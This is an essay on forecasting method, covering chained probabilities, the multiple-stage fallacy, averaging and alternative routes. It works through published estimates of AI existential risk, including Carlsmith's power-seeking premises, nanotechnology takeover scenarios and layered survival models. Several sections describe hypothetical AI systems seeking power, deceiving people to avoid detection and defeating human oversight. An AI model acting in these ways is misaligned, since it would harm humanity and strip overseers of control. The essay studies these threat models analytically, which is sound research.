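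Neither kind of attack was on the forecaster's original list, so some increase is justified. For the cyberattack, the forecaster asks a colleague who hasn't read the story to estimate the probability of three steps. The colleague first lists what could stop each step, including operators using AI to find the flaws before the attackers do and engineers running the grid by hand. The colleague then gives a probability of 0.2 that attackers gain control of enough of the grid, 0.25 that they then use it to cut the power, and 0.2 that the repairs take more than a week. Multiplying these gives 1%. The 0.5% for other attacks is a judgement, because the records contain no such attacks.

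The probability of a blackout is now 6.5%. The story usefully drew attention to attacks, which added 1.5 percentage points to the original 5%, but it also made the AI-aided attack seem eight times as likely as the 1% calculated from the separate estimates. That 1% could easily be wrong, because it depends on three uncertain numbers. If new evidence doubled the chance that attackers gain control, it would rise to 2%, and the forecaster would have to lower the probability of "no such blackout" to 92.5%.

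## Multiplying the links without making the total too low

After estimating every link without letting a story inflate the numbers, the forecaster can multiply the estimates. The product is often far too low, because people find it hard to imagine a world in which the earlier links have already happened. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is the best case to study, because several people and groups have estimated its six links and argued about what the product means.

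### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Silver's article to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, lists its three parts:

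- People don't change their later estimates enough when they assume that the earlier stages have happened.
- They forget that the outcome could come about without some of the stages.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most 25%. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would have only an even chance at each of the other two. Whatever had helped Trump pass the first four would probably help him with the rest.

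Replacing Silver's last two figures with the market's 75% raises the total from 1.6% to 4.7%. Trump won, but one result can't show which figure was better.

### Why people still split claims

Jeff Kaufman defends splitting a prediction into stages in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, using his model of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky had warned that sceptics are tempted to add stages, but Kaufman answered that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks such models make people consider each step and help them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

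Carlsmith's warning that a short argument can hide its assumptions also matters, because some claims do depend on many things all being true. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of predicting that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. The best reason to doubt that prediction is that it requires several unlikely events, and splitting the claim makes this clear.

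Even when a scenario is split into links, therefore, the total is wrong only if the numbers are wrong or somebody treats one route to the outcome as the only one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The report assesses how likely they are to cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070.

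The table gives Carlsmith's estimates from 2021 and two later sets. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote one of them, and Good Judgment collected the other from superforecasters in 2023. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
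| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith was unsure of the 5% estimate. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which arguments were fresh in mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to above 10%, but gave no new figures for each premise.

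In replying to Soares, Carlsmith considered raising the probability of the fifth premise, because if AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, they could probably go much further. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double the product from 5% to 10%.

### Soares's criticism

Soares made this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each of *n* steps a probability of about 50% and end up with a total near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method of multiplying steps.

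Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating the argument with three premises, which also gave about 5%. If using more premises had lowered the estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. But the match is weak evidence, because Carlsmith already knew the longer version's result and tried to keep the two consistent.

Soares also pointed out that the same method can make survival look improbable. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Somebody might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. (Soares offered the numbers as an illustration and didn't endorse them.)

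A 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival leave 72.5% unaccounted for. Both products can be right only as lower bounds, because humanity could survive in other ways and a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. Together they would put the risk between 5% and 77.5%. One way to test a low product for a disaster is to multiply the probabilities of everything needed to avoid it. If that product is also low, neither is a good estimate of the total.

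### What the superforecasters added

The superforecasters' product is 25 times lower than Carlsmith's, even though they gave the first three premises a higher combined probability, 42% compared with his 21%. Their lower total comes entirely from the last three premises, above all from whether AI systems that do enormous damage would go on to disempower everyone. Comparing only the totals would not have shown this, which is a good reason to split a claim even if you distrust the product.

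The last premise is partly about values. Someone might think a future run by AI systems could still be good, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't make anybody an authority on that question.

The superforecasters also put the probability that all six premises are true at 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. The gap may exist because they didn't raise the later estimates enough, or because the product multiplies medians from different forecasters.

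Other people's answers show the same pattern. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Its questions resembled Carlsmith's premises, but set no deadline and assumed that somebody had invented human-level general AI. Daniel Kokotajlo was another reviewer of Carlsmith's report.

| Who answered | Product of the links | Direct estimate |
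|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% |
| Bates's 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| The 14 of them who called themselves experts | 29.6% | 39.1% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 69% | Over 77% |

The product is lower than the direct estimate in every row. Some of the difference is legitimate, because most of the direct estimates also cover catastrophes that don't need every link. The gap is a factor of 1.5 or less in every row except the superforecasters'. Multiplication probably pushes estimates down, but it can't explain why Soares's answer is hundreds of times the superforecasters'. That difference comes from their disagreement about AI.

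### Judging later links in the wrong world

A forecaster can make the total much too low without giving any answer that looks foolish. Take the scenario of a harmful device again, with new numbers. One forecaster estimates each link on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Another means to do the same, but pictures today's factories and today's defences:

| Link | Assuming the earlier links hold | Picturing today's world |
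|---|---|---|
| An AI system designs the device | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Existing factories are able to make it | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Somebody makes it in large numbers | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| The defences fail | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Product | 4.8% | 0.36% |

The second forecaster's last three answers are too low by factors of 3, 2.7 and 1.7, so the total is too low by a factor of about 13. The mistake is easy to make because the first link affects more than the device's design. If AI systems can design the device, they have probably improved factory software too, and attackers may be using them to look for weaknesses in the defences.

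Before estimating a link, it helps to write a few sentences about the world in which the earlier links have happened: the year, what AI systems can do, who has them and what surprised people on the way. The forecaster can then estimate the link for that world. The estimate may be higher or lower than one made without the description.

Knowing about the fallacy isn't enough to avoid it. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and reached a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI:

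- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent AI
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that people don't notice the danger and shut it down in time
- an 80% chance that the AI is then able to disempower everyone

Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and wrote that each figure assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. But it's odd that better methods have the same 30% chance of failing as ordinary training. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which should also lower confidence in the better methods. Raising their chance of failure to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%.

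Harms objected to a different habit, taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a cautious, general-purpose probability. If you split humanity's survival into a hundred years and give each a cautious-looking 99%, you imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within a century. But if you assume that people have already lived safely alongside superintelligent AI for decades, you should give the next year much more than 99%.

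### Links with a shared cause

One hidden cause often affects every link. Suppose a scenario has six links, each with a probability of 0.6 when judged separately. If they are independent, the joint probability is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If all six are more likely when AI progress is fast and less likely when it is slow, the joint probability can be much higher.

A *one-factor Gaussian model* is a simple way to calculate how much higher. It gives each link a score that varies along a bell curve, and the link holds if the score passes a threshold, set here so that each link holds 60% of the time. Half the variance in each score comes from the shared cause and half from things that affect only that link. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5. Once the shared cause is fixed, the links are independent, so plain multiplication is allowed:

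| Shared cause | Each link | All six |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable (one standard deviation below average) | 0.26 | 0.03% |
| Average | 0.64 | 7% |
| Favourable (one standard deviation above average) | 0.91 | 58% |

Averaging over every possible value of the shared cause gives about 22%, nearly five times the result for independent links. Almost all of that 22% comes from cases where the shared cause makes the links more likely.

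The chain rule gives the same 22%, but only if the forecaster raises the estimate at each link, because each success is evidence that the shared cause is favourable. The first link has a probability of 0.60. The second has a probability of 0.73 if the first holds, and the next four have probabilities of 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, each assuming that all the earlier links hold. Unless the links are independent, estimates that stay at 0.6 throughout are a sign that the forecaster may have overlooked the shared cause.

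Nobody knows the true correlation for most scenarios, and 0.5 is only an example. Carlsmith suggests a rougher method that needs no special model, which is to name the shared cause and make it a premise. A forecaster might give fast AI progress an even chance, then give each link a probability of 0.85 if progress is fast and 0.35 if it is slow. Each link still has an overall probability of 0.6, but the probability that all six hold is now 19%.

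### Agreement between forecasters is not dependence between events

Some people have looked for dependence between the premises in the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of his six premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, at least 13 would show this pattern only 0.4% of the time.

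That calculation is unsound. All 15 coefficients come from the same dozen or so people, so a few consistent optimists and pessimists could make nearly all the coefficients positive. Soares's original review also gave only two numbers for the last five premises. The analysis filled in the missing answers by assuming that premises covered by the same number were equally likely, which itself adds some correlation.

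Even a perfect calculation would have measured how people's answers vary together, not whether one event makes the other more likely. If you asked 100 people for the chance of rain tomorrow in Lima and in Oslo, gloomy people might give high answers to both, but that wouldn't mean rain in Lima makes rain in Oslo more likely. Events can also be linked when the answers show no such pattern. Everyone gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads up and a 50% chance of landing tails down, so the answers don't vary, yet the two events always happen together.

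When combining several reviewers' estimates, it is better to multiply each person's answers first and combine the totals afterwards. Suppose an optimist gives each of six links a probability of 0.3 and a pessimist gives each 0.9. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.07% and 53%, which average 27%. Averaging their answers to each link first gives 0.6 per link and a total of only 4.7%. Averaging first assumes that who is right varies at random from link to link. But people are usually optimistic or pessimistic for a general reason, such as a view about how fast AI will improve, and if that reason is right for one link, it is probably right for others.

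### The dispute over averaging

Bates's essay reached a much lower figure than the survey's 18.7%. A simulation picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Bates's best estimate from the results was 1.6%, and more than half of the simulated totals were below 3%. The Future Fund, the grantmaker that organised the contest, had put the risk at about 15% and treated 3% as low enough to change its plans.

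*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* borrows the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The method gives low answers a lot of influence. In a chain of estimates near 60%, replacing one with 10% divides the total by about six, whereas replacing one with 100% raises it by only about two thirds. High and low answers therefore don't cancel out, and most simulated totals are small.

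Two separate choices produced the 1.6%. The simulation mixed answers from different people, and Bates then took a *geometric mean* of the results. A geometric mean multiplies the numbers and takes a root, while the ordinary *arithmetic mean* adds them and divides. (Bates averaged odds in this way and turned the result back into a probability.) The effects are easy to separate:

| How the answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
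|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the arithmetic mean, but changing the type of average divides the result by six or more.

If there are just two estimates, 0.1% and 20%, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability of the disaster is their arithmetic mean, about 10%. The same calculation applies to 2,000 machines, half from a batch in which 0.1% fail each year and half from a batch in which 20% do. About 201 of them will fail in a year, or roughly 10%, so an insurer who can't tell the batches apart has to charge for a 10% risk on each machine.

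The geometric mean is 1.4%, which is about 14 times the lower estimate (0.1%) and about a fourteenth of the higher one (20%). That makes it a fair summary of where opinion lies when people disagree by large factors. But the insurer would go bankrupt using it, and it can't be treated as a probability. The geometric mean of the chances that the disaster *doesn't* happen, 99.9% and 80%, is 89.4%, so the two means add up to only 90.8% instead of 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, as Bates did, solves that problem and gives 1.6% here, which matches Bates's result only by coincidence.

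For a decision about risk, the arithmetic mean is usually the right average, because the 20% estimate might be right and the harm would then be much more likely. But the mean depends almost entirely on how much weight the higher estimate deserves. If the 20% estimate has a one in ten chance of being right, the mean falls from 10% to 2.1%. Arguments about which average to use are often disagreements about whom to believe, and discussing that directly would be more useful.

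Bates mainly argued that any single figure hides the spread, and that finding out whether the risk is high or low is worth a lot of money. Both points are sound whichever average you prefer. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is weaker, because it relies on treating a random mixture of survey answers as a list of possible worlds.

### Deadlines for several technologies at once

Forecast dates can also make a scenario look too near. Suppose it needs three new technologies, and experts say each has an even chance of arriving within 15 years. Because the scenario needs all three, its own chance of happening within 15 years is probably lower than even.

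If the technologies are independent, the chance that all three arrive in time is 0.5³, or 12.5%. To estimate when all three will probably exist, we need to know how each one's chance grows over time. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance, about 4.5% for a median of 15 years. The chance that one technology has arrived after *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−t/15), and the chance that all three have is the cube of that, which reaches one half after about 34 years.

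How the technologies depend on one another changes the answer a great deal:

| Relation between the three technologies | All three within 15 years | Median wait for all three |
|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough brings them all at once | 50% | 15 years |
| They are independent | 12.5% | 34 years |
| Work on each can begin only when the one before is finished | 3.3% | 58 years |

A low probability by a deadline may therefore mean only that the scenario is likely to happen later. In the independent case, the chance rises from 12.5% after 15 years to 42% after 30. Carlsmith also noted that his 5% estimate was for 2070 and would be higher for a later date.

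A constant yearly chance poorly describes a technology that is improving quickly, because the chance of its arrival rises each year. A constant chance also implies that each technology will arrive eventually, which may be false if a step has no known solution.

### The argument against transformative AI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this method in their 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*. They defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten requirements and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones had been met. Multiplying these gave a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

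They thought that even a total of 3% was unlikely, and that a total above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities for the links. But ten links multiply to about 10% if their probabilities average 79%, which is not extreme for links that share causes. Their own probabilities averaged 58%, not far from the 50% that Soares warned about.

The deadline is still 17 years away, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but the evidence since it was made counts against it. The 2023 forecast gave only a 60% chance that anyone would invent the necessary algorithms by 2043. Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and AI systems now complete long software tasks. There has been less progress on the physical links. AI companies are building data centres very quickly, but cheap robots that can do most manual jobs don't exist yet.

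The table compares their figures with two rough revisions. The first revision judges each link by how things look today. The second assumes that the earlier links hold and that they came together by about 2033. Both are judgements, and other people would choose different numbers:

| Link | 2023 paper | As things look today | Given the earlier links, by 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 90% | 90% |
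| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 70% | 90% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 70% | 85% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| Product | 0.4% | 9% | 33% |

The paper estimated the five derailments separately, and its figures multiply to a 38% chance of avoiding all of them. The revisions assume that the risk of derailment is spread evenly over the 20 years to 2043. The chance of avoiding all five is then 44% with 17 years left and 71% over seven years. If the technical links are achieved early, a war or a depression has less time to interrupt them. A derailment might also only delay progress, without ruling out success by 2043.

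The right-hand column is higher mainly because achieving one link makes others more likely. If AI systems learned faster than humans, they could do the research that makes robots better and chips cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said their estimates were conditional, so they weren't simply multiplying separate probabilities, but a 16% chance of low running costs looks far too small for a world that already has the algorithms and the fast learning.

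The 33% assumes an early date, which may be wrong, so it isn't a forecast either. But even the 9% is more than 20 times the paper's figure.

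## Adding other routes to the same outcome, with nanotechnology as the case

Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives the probability of one route. Other routes could lead to the same outcome, so the forecaster still has to add their probabilities. People often argue about this step, because anyone whose scenario is implausible can reply that there are other routes. They have had this argument for years about AI takeover through nanotechnology, so it is a good case for working out when the reply is sound.

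### From Drexler's proposal to a takeover scenario

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex structures by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. Researchers call this *mechanosynthesis*. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* presented designs for such machines and calculated their performance. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that atoms would stick to the tools meant to place them. In the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler answers that he had always proposed guiding chemical reactions mechanically, not handling single atoms.

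Drexler expected progress in stages, according to Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes from a conversation with him. Early devices would join biological molecules or similar building blocks. People would use those devices to make better ones, and eventually *nanofactories* that work in dry conditions and turn simple molecules into objects made of hard materials. A separate Open Philanthropy overview found little agreement about whether this technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when anyone might succeed.

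Yudkowsky turned these stages into a takeover scenario. A reader of titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) quotes an early version. A superintelligent AI works out how to design proteins, orders some from a commercial laboratory and uses them to make a simple molecular machine. That machine makes a better one, and after a few more stages the AI has tiny machines made of diamond-like material. In a later version, the tiny machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everybody at once.

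The scenario has at least six links:

| Link | Does it apply to other AI takeover scenarios? |
|---|---|
| An AI system far better than humans at science exists and tries to take over | Yes, nearly all |
| Machines of this kind are physically possible | No |
| The AI finds a working design with few experiments | Partly: most new weapons need some experiments |
| It gets the first machines made before anybody stops it | Partly: most scenarios need people or robots to do physical work |
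| The machines copy themselves and spread quickly | No |
| Human defences fail | Yes, though the defences differ |

### The record of diamond mechanosynthesis

titotal, a computational physicist, looked into how far researchers had got with the third link. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began work on diamond mechanosynthesis in the early 2000s. It planned to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

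As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the collaboration's list was theoretical or computational. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The better of two versions removed the atoms again four times out of five, and the tools also tended to fuse together. A later paper reported success every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

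Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had started out as a critic, led the only experimental team that joined the project. After ten months the team had a few images of a diamond surface, which were too blurred to show whether a tool had placed anything there. The team then moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

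titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever arrived. Supporters had been far more hopeful. In 1999 Yudkowsky's own guess was no later than 2010.

This is good evidence that diamond is a difficult material, but weak evidence that nobody could ever succeed. Very few people worked on the problem, they had less money than they wanted, and the experiments on diamond lasted less than a year. Still, nobody has publicly demonstrated the machines for building solids that the 2007 nanosystems roadmap planned for, which makes the pessimistic view somewhat more convincing.

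Advanced AI could do the work of far more researchers. titotal doubted that this would help enough, because the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, and approximate answers need testing. People would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why experiments failed. An AI system could try to replace them with an automated laboratory, but building one would probably take years too.

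### Replies from biology and from other designs

Yudkowsky and Soares answer such doubts in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that tiny self-copying factories already exist. Algae, for example, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Every living cell also contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions.

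They add that evolution is a poor designer. It can usually reach a design only through a series of small, individually useful changes, and it builds mostly with proteins, which rely on weak forces to keep their shape. Engineers don't have these limits, and aircraft already carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can.

These examples show that *some* self-copying molecular machine is physically possible, but not how long an AI system would take to design a hard, dry, general-purpose one. Aircraft outperform birds, but only after many years of test flights and crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends much less on the algae than on their guess that the task is mostly a matter of thinking and that the testing would be fairly short.

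In the comments on titotal's post, the probability estimates depend heavily on the choice of material. One commenter guessed that a million superintelligent AI systems would have about a 50% chance of inventing some very powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5% chance of inventing one made of diamond-like material. titotal put the diamond version at between 0% and 10%, and was over 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible in principle. The two therefore agreed about diamond and roughly agreed about what physics allows, but disagreed about whether so many superintelligent systems would exist and cooperate, and about how quickly the systems could do the experiments.

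Yudkowsky, who also joined the discussion, had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria. But titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new phrase gave readers nothing specific to check.

Since 2023, the scenario has gained the most support from progress on proteins. Predicting a protein's shape was a step in Yudkowsky's early story, and AI can now do this well for many proteins. Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that better protein design has reopened a path to useful molecular machinery. This progress makes the early stages more likely, but the later stages still require moving from biological materials to hard solids.

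### How the 2025 book uses nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rest their argument on nanotechnology. They write that their guess about it "isn't critical" to the book, and in Part II's takeover story, an AI system wins without any general ability to build things atom by atom. Drexler similarly says readers can largely set nanotechnology aside for present purposes, because other physical capabilities that AI makes possible matter enough for policy.

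Nanotechnology is therefore only an example, and most of the book's argument holds without it. But the argument then depends on other routes to the same outcome, which need their own evidence.

The website is less consistent on this point than the book. It calls the technology optional, but it also says that a superintelligent AI will most likely find something at least as powerful, after which "humanity just loses". That is a strong prediction about an unnamed technology, and titotal's evidence gives some indirect reason to doubt it. If one promising technology needed far more experiments than its supporters expected, others may too.

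### Many ways to fail and many ways to defend

Soares thinks catastrophe is likely because survival requires so much to go right. Someone has to find a safe way of using advanced AI, and a leading organisation needs enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of making the systems safe. The organisation also has to notice warning signs, tell real solutions from false ones and keep its technology from leaking. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90%.

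These conditions are correlated, as Soares accepts, mainly because they all depend on how competent people are. Listing more conditions therefore can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that Soares has misjudged human competence.

Soares's list explains how humanity could end up facing a hostile superintelligent AI, but not how the AI would win. One reader complained that Soares had treated its victory as almost certain without stating this as a premise. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly observes that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is hard, an AI system has to weigh the chance of failure before it tries.

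Defenders of the assumption argue that the AI's abilities could come from many possible sources. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages such as speed and mathematical skill, and argues that any of several would be enough for AI to quickly outperform humans in science. This supports the first link in the table, but it doesn't show that being better at science is enough to defeat everybody.

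Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that humans are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together, so being somewhat cleverer than one person isn't much of an advantage. The Manhattan Project needed 100,000 people for several years, even with a genius among them. AI systems may also lack money, legal rights, allies and people's trust.

The comparison with one genius matters less if many AI systems work together, and Grace accepts that a large enough group could make great progress. But the points about money, rights and trust still apply to a group.

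In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. If a delay can't last forever, for example, they count it as no delay at all. Someone with the same habit would hear that an AI has many options and conclude that it can't fail.

There are many defences too, and a single obstacle can block many attacks. If an AI system needs people to do its physical work, it faces that obstacle whether it uses nanotechnology, biology or robotics. People also control the electricity it runs on. An AI system that cannot overcome such an obstacle gains little from having many plans that all depend on overcoming it.

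### The arithmetic of routes

Suppose an outcome has three routes with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%. Adding them gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts futures in which two routes both work more than once. If the routes are independent, the outcome fails to happen only when all three fail:

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 9.7%

If somebody shows that the 5% route is impossible, the total falls to 1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 4.9%. The objection removes about half of the risk, and "there are other routes" correctly describes the rest.

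Now suppose all three routes share a precondition, such as an AI system that wants to take over, with a probability of 20%. Given the precondition, the routes have chances of 25%, 15% and 10%, and are independent of one another. Each route's overall probability is the same as before, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, and so on. The totals are slightly lower:

- With all three routes: 0.2 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.90) = 8.5%
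- Without the first: 0.2 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.90) = 4.7%

With so few routes, dependence between them hardly matters. However they are related, the total probability must lie between the largest single probability (5%) and the sum (10%). This range is much narrower than the one forecasters usually face when they multiply the probabilities of links in a chain.

Dependence matters a great deal when somebody claims that there are dozens of routes. The table gives each route a probability of 3%:

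| Number of routes | Independent | Sharing a precondition with a 20% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 16% |
| 50 | 78% | 20% |

The right-hand column cannot exceed 20%, however many routes a clever AI system finds. A forecaster told of countless routes should therefore identify what they all require and estimate its probability first. If that shared precondition is very likely, having many routes can make the outcome close to certain.

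The 4.7% estimate applies if the first route failed for a reason specific to it, such as the chemistry of diamond. If it failed because new technologies need years of experiments even when AI designs them, the other routes are also less likely to work. Lowering their chances from 15% to 8% and from 10% to 5% reduces the total to 2.5%.

### Replacing a route changes its other links

Someone who can no longer defend one route to an outcome may propose another. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* first argues that there are so many possible designs that some version of Drexler's machines probably works. If none does, it argues, an AI system could combine living things with large machines. If that is impossible too, the AI could build self-replicating robot factories, which would be enough to replace human industry.

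Robot factories are much more plausible than diamond bacteria, but they are large and people would notice them. One commenter expected that an AI system with no better tools would first have to win the trust of governments and investors, and that humanity might then get two or three chances to correct a mistake. Substituting robot factories therefore makes the design link more likely but the "before anybody stops it" link less likely.

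Its speed is also uncertain. The post cites an estimate that such a factory could double about every five weeks, so one factory would become more than 1,000 in a year. Another commenter guessed that a machine shop would need about five years to copy its own equipment, not counting parts it couldn't make at all, such as electronics. The second estimate is about 50 times slower, and if it is right, people have years to respond.

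The substitute therefore needs its own full set of estimates. It would be a mistake to give the robot story the nanotechnology story's high probability of success just because both end with machines that copy themselves.

### A model with four layers of survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection:

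- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any layer works. This is a "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, then by the chain rule the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

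The model doesn't depend on which weapon the AI would use, and Cappelen and colleagues say they won't compare viruses, military weapons and other methods. They define "extremely powerful" as having the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so evidence like titotal's counts towards the technical plateau only if it applies to every other method as well.

They argue that starting from survival puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who would have to be unreasonably confident in their survival stories to rule out any significant risk. Whether that is true depends on what "significant" means. Four layers that each have a 68% chance of holding bring the risk down to about 1%, and four at 82% bring it down to about 0.1%. Neither 68% nor 82% looks absurd for a single layer. But multiplying the chances of failure can mislead, because the fourth layer is probably more likely to fail in a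 world where the other three have failed.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises the model on this point. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment fails, the oversight methods that rely on aligned AI fail too. If those methods account for half of oversight's chance of success, that chance falls from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. If another share of oversight's chance of success depends on bans on research, which have also failed by then, the risk rises to 10.4%.

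The formula was already correct, since it uses conditional probabilities. Grossi objects to using an even chance as the default for a later layer. The replacement figures are no better supported, because they come from dividing oversight into two or three equally likely kinds. Someone who divided it differently would get different figures without having learned anything new.

Grossi also considers ways humanity might survive that nobody has thought of. One extra layer of protection with an even chance of preventing catastrophe halves the risk to about 3.1%, and four such layers reduce it to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many of these layers there are, so Grossi concludes that the total risk can't have a definite value or even a range. Unknown routes to catastrophe present the same difficulty, but they would increase the total.

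Trying to strengthen one layer can weaken another. If governments cut AI safety research as part of a ban and the ban then fails, people may have only outdated tools for controlling a powerful system. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives another example, in which restricting access to advanced AI may reduce misuse but can also concentrate power. Layers and routes that look independent may therefore become connected once people act on them.

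### Examining routes one at a time

Researchers can examine each route individually rather than argue about routes in general. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon for the US research institute RAND, considers whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not show that any of these would definitely succeed, but they could not rule extinction out either. All three would be extremely difficult, because people are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt to disasters.

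The study also identified abilities that an AI system would need in every case. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and keep running without humans to maintain it. These are shared preconditions in the sense used above. If the probability that all of them are met is 5%, the combined probability of the three routes can't be more than 5%.

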